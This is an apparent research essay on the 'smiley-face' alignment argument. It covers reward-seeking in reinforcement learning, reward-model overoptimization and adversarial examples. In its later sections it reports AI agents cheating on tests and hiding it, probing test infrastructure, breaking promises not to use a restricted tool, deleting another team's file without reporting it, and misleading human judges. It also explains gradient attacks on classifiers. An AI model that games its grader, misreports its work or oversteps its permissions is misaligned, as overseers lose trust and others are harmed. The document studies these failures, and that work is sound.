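This adds to the argument because the recognizer correctly predicts the labelers' judgments everywhere, including where those judgments are wrong, so it hasn't misgeneralized. A more capable recognizer is more likely to find the pattern in the labelers' mistakes. The excellent recognizers Hibbard forecasts would therefore not prevent this problem unless the labels were excellent too.

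"Magical Categories" contains evidence for both sides of the historical question. A third commenter quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky calls the real problem "one of communication", meaning the problem of conveying category boundaries that no training data can fully specify. That clearly favors the view that the story is about a badly learned concept. But later in the essay, Yudkowsky introduces the wired smiles by supposing that Hibbard has succeeded in conveying the concept, so the essay can't be about bad concepts alone.

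"It will know but not care" mostly fails as a reply to Hibbard, because he planned to get what the AI cares about right at the start and never relied on its later understanding of human values. The claim that nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a given concept is more interesting, because it also counts against the smiley-face story. The commenter asked what, concretely, someone would do with a finished classifier of video frames to make a separate AI optimize for it. The reply was that a classifier is much the same kind of thing as a utility function, since both turn a complicated input into a simple output, and that the AI would apply it to its predictions of the future. From this, an engineer would know what to compute, but not whether a trained AI would act on the result.

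### Whether the AI would choose by score

In his essay, Yudkowsky takes choice by score for granted. He mocks the idea that a few examples of good and bad things are enough, and sums up the final step as "Hook that up to an expected utility maximizer and you're done!" An expected utility maximizer works out the likely results of each plan, scores them, and carries out the plan with the highest expected score. If the engineers build one, it chooses by score by design. But Hibbard's machines get "reinforced", and reinforcement learning doesn't work that way.

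The AI researcher Alex Turner made this objection in 2022. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the policy acts, a reward arrives, and training adjusts the policy's internal numbers:

adjustment = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more probable.

The reward only sets how strongly training reinforces whatever produced the action. The policy doesn't have to represent the reward, let alone have it as a goal. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds pleasant, with "cognition-updater".

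His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash, cans and how to grip things, so the button strengthens those patterns. Later the robot learns that the button changes it, but nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to seize the button. If the robot has come to care about clearing away trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons. People avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons, even when they know how good the drugs would feel.

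Certain learning methods have been proved to end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner answers that the proofs assume the agent tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. He also rejects the argument that training selects for agents that want reward. If a robot gets rewards only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching goals. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but the animals it produced mostly want other things.

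Turner also applied the point to smiles. He expects that rewarding an AI for making people smile would create a collection of habits that depend on the situation, such as telling a joke when a person is near. He calls the common suggestion that such an AI would paralyze people's faces into smiling a highly nontrivial claim about what the training would create inside it. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarizes a related essay, in which Turner criticizes the strategy of writing down what people want very precisely and then getting the AI to care about nothing else. He thinks each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

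If Turner is right, some failures remain possible, because training is itself a search. It tries many behaviors and keeps the ones that score well, so a policy can learn flattery without wanting a high score. But training can reinforce only behavior that occurs during training, and no AI will have made molecular smiley faces there. To fill the galaxy with them, an AI must carry some goal from training into situations where it has never received a reward, and work out for itself what would satisfy that goal.

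That goal needn't be the score. It might be smiling people, or something related that always accompanied reward in training. In a well-known experiment, an agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. In such a case, it no longer matters how the recognizer would classify molecular smiley-faces, because the AI doesn't use the recognizer to choose its actions. The policy's goal may still misgeneralize and ruin the outcome, and improving the recognizer on cases that never come up in training won't prevent that.

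### Replies to Turner

Turner limited the claim to model-free methods, which adjust behavior directly without planning ahead. Answering the question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd points out that people plan with a model of the world at least some of the time, and that the AI systems worth worrying about will too. Herd expects these systems to optimize for reward even more than people do, unless someone builds them very carefully to avoid it. Turner accepts that AIXI, the idealized learner, is a reward maximizer, but doubts that it resembles anything real training produces.

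Another reply is that researchers try many designs and keep the ones that earn the most reward, so the field as a whole may favor reward-seeking policies even if a single training run doesn't. In the discussion of *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities*, Turner answers that this selection pressure is probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

One objection to the picture of scattered habits is that it fits less intelligent systems, and that in more intelligent ones the habits will merge into a few large-scale goals. This is plausible for an AI that has to settle conflicts between its habits, but it doesn't follow that they will merge into the goal of getting a high score.

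Turner later conceded the most damaging point against the 2022 argument, which is that a language model has read about reward, reinforcement learning and scheming AIs before it receives its first reward. The argument relied partly on timing. Reward-seeking has to take hold early in training to become an agent's main goal, when the agent doesn't yet know what reward is. That holds for a robot that starts from nothing, but if a language model already has thoughts about getting a high score, training can strengthen them. By 2025, Turner considered reward-seeking more likely than before, but still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't produce it spontaneously.

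Turner also said what would prove him wrong. A system trained by standard methods would have to choose getting more reward over doing the task when it couldn't do both, in over 70% of cases and in many kinds of situation. It would also have to interfere with the reward itself. An AI that writes the expected answers into a program to pass its tests doesn't qualify, because it has found an unintended way to do well on the task as set. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model toward rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

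Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that altering the universe makes sense only for an agent that cares about the distant future. Someone who mostly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game gathering resources for better chess. Suppose that molecular pictures take twenty years to arrange, and that an AI halves the weight it gives to a point of score for every year it has to wait. It will prefer the pictures only if they score more than about a million times as high as smiling humans. In the example above they scored nearly a billion times as high, so it would still choose them. If it halves the weight every month, the required factor rises to about 10⁷². Choosing by score is therefore dangerous on this scale only if the AI is fairly patient.

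### How current agents treat their graders

The most direct test so far is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems for deception. The paper calls a model reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever assigns the score, such as a reward model. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

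Models may distrust what they read in a prompt, so the team changed the models' beliefs by further training. They wrote articles, papers and textbook passages as if some fact were true, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that graders reward a certain feature, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

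grader gap = rate of the feature in the first copy − rate of the feature in the second copy.

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows the leadership has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. The contrast matters because a single belief can change behavior for innocent reasons. For example, a model that learns graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too.

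The team applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps stayed small when the documents set authorities other than the grader against each other.

Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* also reports a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference between the two conditions grew from 16 points to 78.

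This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it thinks earns a high score, which Turner's 2022 argument had roughly made seem unlikely. It doesn't meet Turner's later criteria, because the models weren't interfering with the reward. The method also can't distinguish a model that values a high score from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Choosing between two familiar options is also very different from searching through all possible outcomes for the highest score.

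The missing safety training may matter too. A commenter under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* expected safety training to strengthen obedience to OpenAI's leadership, and noted that it would be odd for leaders to have strong views on quotation marks or loops. But the commenter also observed that gpt-oss-120b, an open model with safety training, follows the grader too. Højmark and colleagues report an average gap of 33 points for gpt-oss-120b on one coding feature, and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat.

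There is much more evidence about cheating, but it is harder to interpret. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and examined all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. An instruction to solve the task legitimately, and then a stricter one, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

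Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cyber tasks, and that most of them wouldn't admit it when asked. An agent that cared only about its score might well behave like this, since the strictest prompt warned that cheating meant automatic failure. So might an agent that follows instructions most of the time.

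An experiment on groups of agents distinguishes the explanations better. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Vaid then showed agents a teammate's cheat and changed only its label. Nearly all of them copied a cheat labeled "accepted", as an agent seeking acceptance would. But most also copied one labeled "rejected", which makes little sense for such an agent and looks more like imitation.

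Cheating also varies widely between models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and another Gemini 4 model, Hydrogen, in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, nearly eighty times the rate for Astra. The developers of all these models use reinforcement learning, so it can't by itself determine how often an agent cheats.

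Besides tampering with a score, Gray Swan's rates include agents that cross a boundary or defeat the purpose of their task, which needn't have anything to do with a grader. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

A low rate is also ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may do very well on safety tests because it aims for whatever the test rewards. If Astra's agents suspected that somebody was grading them for honesty, we would expect a rate as low as 0.8% from both reward-seekers and honest agents.

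## What happens when language models are optimized against reward models

Training can push a language model's answers toward higher scores from a reward model whether or not high scores are among the language model's goals. Researchers can therefore measure how this pressure affects the answers without determining what those goals are. Typically, the answers improve at first and then get worse, even as the reward model's score, which is a proxy for quality, keeps rising. This later stage is called overoptimization.

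### A large reward model in place of people

Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes a great many judgments, which would be expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this in 2022 by letting a large reward model play the part of the target. This is the gold reward model, and its score counts as the true quality of an answer. The experiment has four steps:

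1. A language model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and the gold model labels the answer it scores higher as the preferred one.
2. Researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels.
3. They optimize a policy against the proxy alone.
4. As the pressure increases, they track the gold score against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference in size. A reward model generally can't represent human judgment exactly, and a small model generally can't imitate a much larger one exactly either.

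Gao and colleagues applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The policy itself doesn't change, but the answers that survive have a different distribution, whose KL divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence is about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, training changes the policy step by step, and researchers have to measure the divergence.

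### The curves from 2022

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe how far the gold score rises above its starting value:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The researchers fit α and β to the data. Roughly, α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends downward. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain returns to zero at a KL divergence of 25, or the best of about 200 billion answers. Halving β would double the peak gain and move the peak to a KL divergence of 25.

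Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. But it is still a fitted curve, and although it implies that the gold score eventually falls without limit, the experiment can't show whether that happens far beyond a KL divergence of 10. The formula for reinforcement learning also fails very close to the start of training, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

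Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. KL divergence is therefore a useful measure of optimization pressure within one method but a poor way to compare methods. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL divergence without adding pressure.

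Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence, but it did not improve the gold score at the same divergence. The penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend heavily on the training settings.

### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The policy then contains an implicit reward model, the kind that did badly on reworded answers in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

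Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts. They used three sizes of language model and seven limits on how far training could move the policy. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the limit was loose, policies often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

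Both the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning and a simple quadratic in d fit these results well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

Rafailov and colleagues show how this can happen using one prompt with three possible answers. The training data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring answer 1 to answer 2 and the other preferring answer 2 to answer 1. If the two answers started out equally probable, the training loss is at its minimum as long as they stay equally probable. The loss is the same whether each has a probability of 50% or each has 1% and the third answer has 98%. Nobody has judged the third answer, so it may be terrible. Yudkowsky's table of labeled pictures has the same gap, but here the gap directly affects what the policy writes.

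### How much pressure a given amount of data supports

The 2022 experiment found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K the KL budget, the largest KL divergence that the policy may reach. The achievable gain in the gold score then grows roughly in proportion to

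√min(ln M, K).

They derive this from a simple model. Every possible answer has its own gold score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of these answers suit any given prompt. Whatever method the developers use to learn from the comparisons,

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy gets within a constant factor of this limit. The table gives the limit, in standard deviations, for the case where one answer in a hundred suits the prompt.

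| KL budget K | 3,000 comparisons | 300,000 comparisons | 30 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 2.87 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 2.87 | 4.17 | 5.16 |

The data grow along each row, and the pressure grows along each column. With a budget of 4, going from 3,000 comparisons to 30 million doesn't raise the limit, because the policy can't move far enough to use the extra information. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the budget from 8 to 16 raises the limit only from 4.00 to 4.17, and larger budgets don't raise it further.

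Best-of-n sampling shows why K should grow like ln M. Because its KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, adding 1 to the budget allows a choice among about 2.7 times as many answers. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, that is 6,000 answers. The proxy can help find the best of these, but since the scores are independent, it has no information about any other answer. Searching through a million answers is then no better than searching through those 6,000. Using 2.7 times as many answers takes 2.7 times as many comparisons, so the useful budget rises by 1 whenever the data grow by that factor, and by 2.3 when they grow tenfold.

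To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt for 128 new prompts. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers gives a KL divergence of about 8.

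For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any level of pressure. With the smallest type of proxy, a curve based on √ln M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The fit remained good when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and when they reweighted answers by their proxy scores instead of keeping only the best one.

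These results are strong evidence that the returns from more data diminish very quickly. They are weaker evidence for the square root, since plain ln M accounted for 99.0% of the variation in the same peaks and fit slightly better with noisy labels. The square root fit better for the two larger types of proxy. The fits are to the height of the peak, so they don't directly test the advice on how large K should be. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or ask people for judgments, and leave both to future work.

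### Where the fall comes from

These experiments help separate the two readings of the smiley-face argument. The proxy doesn't change during a best-of-n experiment, so it gives an overrated answer the same score whether n is 10 or 60,000. Only the search becomes stronger as n grows, so misgeneralization alone can't explain why the gold score rises before it falls.

Strong search makes the gold score fall from its peak only if the proxy rates some answers higher than the evidence justifies. In the model that Aouad and colleagues use, the ideal proxy gives each answer its expected gold score, based on the comparisons. An answer that nobody has compared with anything gets an average score, so the search doesn't pick it over an answer that the comparisons show is good. With this proxy, the gain in gold score levels off as K grows.

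Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to this kind of error. As optimization continues, the policy's answers become less like the ones the proxy learned from, and the proxy's scores become less reliable. Independent, normally distributed errors would only have slowed the gold score's rise. Gao and colleagues interpret the smaller β of larger proxies as a sign that these proxies are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

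Lambert seems to disagree, writing that overoptimization "isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem." But that claim is about the policy, not the reward model. The reward model can still generalize badly to the answers the policy now writes.

The curve therefore appears only when the reward model misjudges some answers and the search is strong enough to find them, which agrees with the simple arithmetic for the smiley-face story. Better data or a larger proxy reward model moves the peak to a higher level of optimization pressure. Stronger search moves the policy toward the peak and then past it.

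Under the simplest form of the 2026 rule, the number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to the number of answers searched. An AI that could in effect choose among 10¹⁰⁰ outcomes would need something like 10¹⁰⁰ comparisons to get the full benefit. Collecting that many is impossible, but the figure depends on the same unrealistic assumption as Marklund and colleagues' theorem, that one answer's quality gives no information about another's.

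### Accurate reward models that give bad results

Fluri and colleagues' theorem about low error and high regret fits this pattern. Best-of-n sampling makes it easy to see how the two are compatible. An answer can appear in any of the n draws, so selection can make it at most n times as likely as before. If the proxy's average error on the policy's original answers is ε, then

average error on selected answers ≤ n × ε.

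Suppose ε is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among answers selected as the best of 10, the average error is at most 0.01. For the best of 1,000, the bound is 1, the full range of the scale, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Tests of real reward models confirm that accuracy is a poor guide to how good a policy will be after optimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), policies tended to improve less when their reward models were more accurate on RewardBench2, a standard set of test questions. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted improvement much better. When Rafailov and colleagues compared models of the same size, they found little or no relation between the accuracy of an implicit reward model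 and the quality of the policy that contained it.

Part of the reason, as *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows mathematically, is that errors among the best answers cause most of the harm. A proxy that ranks bad answers in the wrong order does little harm, since a strong search discards them all. A proxy that can't distinguish good answers from excellent ones may look fine at a small KL divergence, but the policy's results collapse as the divergence grows.

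Label errors can also weaken a reward model while barely lowering its accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on human preferences after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But as more labels were reversed, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank steadily. The gap had halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

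Wu then used these reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the selected answers with a gold-standard model trained on the original labels. When half of the labels were reversed, the selected answers were no better than randomly chosen ones, but the proxy scores still rose with every increase in the number of answers. Someone who watched only the proxy score would have thought the optimization was working. An ordinary accuracy test would have caught this case, because the reward model was no more accurate than chance, but it might well miss the milder damage from reversing 10% of the labels.

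Training on random labels also revealed an inductive bias toward longer answers. Reversing half of the labels removed all information about which answers people preferred, but the smaller model's scores still rose with length, and more strongly than when it was trained on the original labels.

### What a gold model can't show

A gold reward model is a network trained on human judgments, so it has errors of its own. The experiment detects an error only if the proxy makes it and the gold model doesn't. If both overrate confident answers, for example, a policy that learns to sound confident raises both scores, and the researchers record an improvement.

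Suppose the gold score is the target plus an error, and the proxy score is the gold score plus a second error. The target and the two errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. An answer with a proxy score of 6 then has an average gold score of 4 but an average target value of only 2. Researchers who measured improvement by the gold score would report twice the real improvement. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to human judges.

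The gold model's scores may also be too high or too low for the strange answers that heavy optimization produces. In the 2022 experiment, its labels had no noise, since the answer with the higher score was always labeled as better. Real proxies are usually trained on less consistent labels, because people contradict themselves and each other.

Replacing the gold model with people would remove some of these problems, but human choices are also only a proxy. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a two-stage failure in which a reward model first learns a bias toward agreement from human comparisons, and optimization against the fixed reward can then amplify it.

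Wu also tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as if the participant had chosen it, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had picked an answer about Venus and the name Lucifer, then praised the other answer, which was wrong, as specific and accurate. This is good evidence that people often can't tell why they preferred an answer. It doesn't show that 91% of their original choices were mistaken, because the experimenter made the swaps afterwards.

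### Studies with human judges

Most research on overoptimization still relies on artificial judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores throughout training. Its more realistic test uses GPT-4o in place of people.

Some researchers check the AI judge against a few human judgments. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two authors independently compared 200 pairs of answers. They agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs, and each agreed with the AI judge on about 75%. But the answers came from a policy trained with a method designed to prevent reward hacking, so the check is little evidence of how the AI judge would handle answers from a badly overoptimized policy.

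In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models against different reward models and let visitors to a public website vote on the results. Running this full process for every new reward model costs too much, so they wanted to know which cheaper tests of a reward model predict the votes.

The most direct test of whether optimization misleads people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers hired people to judge computer programs and answers to questions about long stories, under time limits. After training against a reward, the models persuaded these judges more often but were hardly more correct. The judges also accepted more of the wrong answers. This looks like overoptimization with human approval as the proxy and correctness as the target.

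Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged this result in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. If a policy can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognize it, training can teach the policy little except how to sound convincing. Wen told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help that the reward model lacked.

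They then repeated one of the experiments with the full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, where guessing would give 50%. When they removed the restored text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story mattered. They did not repeat the human part of the study or the programming task. Their criticism makes the original result weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, though they agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

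The most careful recent measurements with human ratings cover only very gentle pressure. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with a fixed collection of texts that several people have rated. They give more weight to texts with high proxy scores and calculate how the average human rating changes. For a small KL divergence K, they prove that

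gain ≈ A√K + BK.

A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the first term predicts a gain of 0.22 at K = 0.1. B corrects for how well people rate texts with extreme proxy scores. If A is positive and B is negative, the gain is starting to level off. The best-of-n curve from 2022 has the same form, with −β in place of B.

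Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest. For a collection of summaries, the average gain at K = 0.1 was 0.215 rating points. The prediction was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.031 when they left out B. So even under light optimization pressure, the ordinary correlation between a proxy and human ratings leaves out information that measurably improves the prediction.

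But a negative B doesn't predict that human ratings will eventually fall, and Choi and colleagues don't claim that it does. They checked the formula in detail only up to a KL divergence of 0.1. Picking the better of two answers gives a divergence of about 0.19, and the best-of-n experiments from 2022 went as far as 10.

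## What adversarial inputs show about learned categories

Best-of-n sampling finds a reward model's mistakes by trial and error. Someone with a copy of a network can find its mistakes much faster by calculating which small changes to an input would alter the output most. Researchers have studied this kind of search mainly on image classifiers, which are also the systems most similar to Hibbard's recognizer.

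### Following the gradient

When a network trains on labeled pictures, a number called the loss measures how wrong its answers are. The training procedure calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each parameter, and then adjusts the parameters to make the loss smaller. An attacker can leave the parameters alone and calculate the gradient for the pixels instead, then make each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever makes the loss larger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do this in a single step:

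altered picture = picture + ε × sign of the gradient at each pixel.

Here ε is the size of the change to each pixel value, and the sign is +1 or −1.

Their paper also explains why changes too faint for people to notice can be enough. Suppose a classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A color picture 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values. If each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each value moves by 0.007 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers keep them close to linear because that makes them easier to train.

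Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, found by search, reduced accuracy to 0%. They describe adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling around a picture seldom finds.

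Adversarial inputs therefore combine the two readings of the smiley-face argument. The network would misclassify the altered picture whether or not anyone made it, as the misgeneralization reading requires, but almost nobody would come across the picture without searching for it. In the simple classifier above, a random change would have a 1 in 2^150,528 chance of matching the best one, while the gradient gives the best one in a single calculation. So the number of random draws is a poor measure of what a search can find when the searcher can inspect the proxy.

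### Overfitting

An early guess was that the networks had overfitted to accidental features of their training pictures. This would be a simple form of the misgeneralization reading, and the natural remedy would be more data.

The main evidence against the view that each network's mistakes come from its own accidents is that adversarial inputs carry over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues found this even for networks trained on separate halves of the data. When they compared two networks of different sizes, changes made to fool the smaller one also fooled the larger one on 6.6% of digits, and changes made to fool the larger one fooled the smaller one on 20.3%. Larger random changes fooled neither. These percentages are modest, but if the mistakes were accidents of each network, they should hardly carry over at all.

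### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that many of the patterns behind these errors are useful. In their definition, a feature is any number calculated from a picture. With two classes labeled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

average of (label × feature) > 0.

A useful feature is also robust if its average correlation with the correct label remains positive after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every picture. A faint texture common in photographs of cats could be useful without being robust. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over the texture.

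To test this, the team altered a picture, say of a dog, very slightly until an ordinary classifier labeled it a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". They did this for a whole training set with ten classes, picking each new label at random, so the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so visible features such as ears consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was still 43.7%.

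This is striking evidence that the alterations contain something that helps to classify real pictures, though researchers dispute where it comes from. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabeled, and it also did better than expected on correctly labeled ones. The wrong labels came from a trained model, so they contained information about what that model had learned. Wallace argues that the altered pictures pass on information in the same way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether the faint patterns are useful. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and mention adversarial inputs that another researcher built without such patterns.

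If this explanation is right about most cases, it supports Yudkowsky's version of the misgeneralization reading. "Looks like a cat to people" and "contains the faint texture" fit the same labels, just as "cloudy sky" and "contains a tank" did in the tank legend. Collecting more photographs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the texture would predict their labels too.

### Geometry

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task without textures. A network has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 and are in 500-dimensional space, so each input is a list of 500 numbers.

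A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, but a gradient search still found errors. The nearest known error to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The team proved that this has to happen on a high-dimensional sphere. However the errors are arranged, the average distance to the nearest one is at most roughly

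z / √(number of dimensions),

where z is how many standard deviations above average a value on the bell curve must be to be as rare as an error. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. An error rate of one in a billion gives only about 0.27. Making errors ten million times rarer therefore moves them less than three times as far away.

This explanation comes closest to the optimization reading. The search stayed on the two spheres, so the misclassified points belong to the training distribution but are rare. Learning still matters, though, because a network of a simpler design, well suited to the task, learned a perfect boundary when it had an unlimited supply of fresh points. With only a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million samples, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes. It made no errors on the samples because the errors along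 different axes canceled out for almost every point.

In another test, the team started this network with a perfect boundary and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly because ordinary training only improves the average. Within 1,000 steps, the search could find errors again.

Real pictures are less uniform than points on a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of pictures and was an average distance of 6.59 from a picture. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, far closer than geometry requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial inputs, and that the sphere result doesn't prove that robustness on real images is impossible.

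### Squiggles

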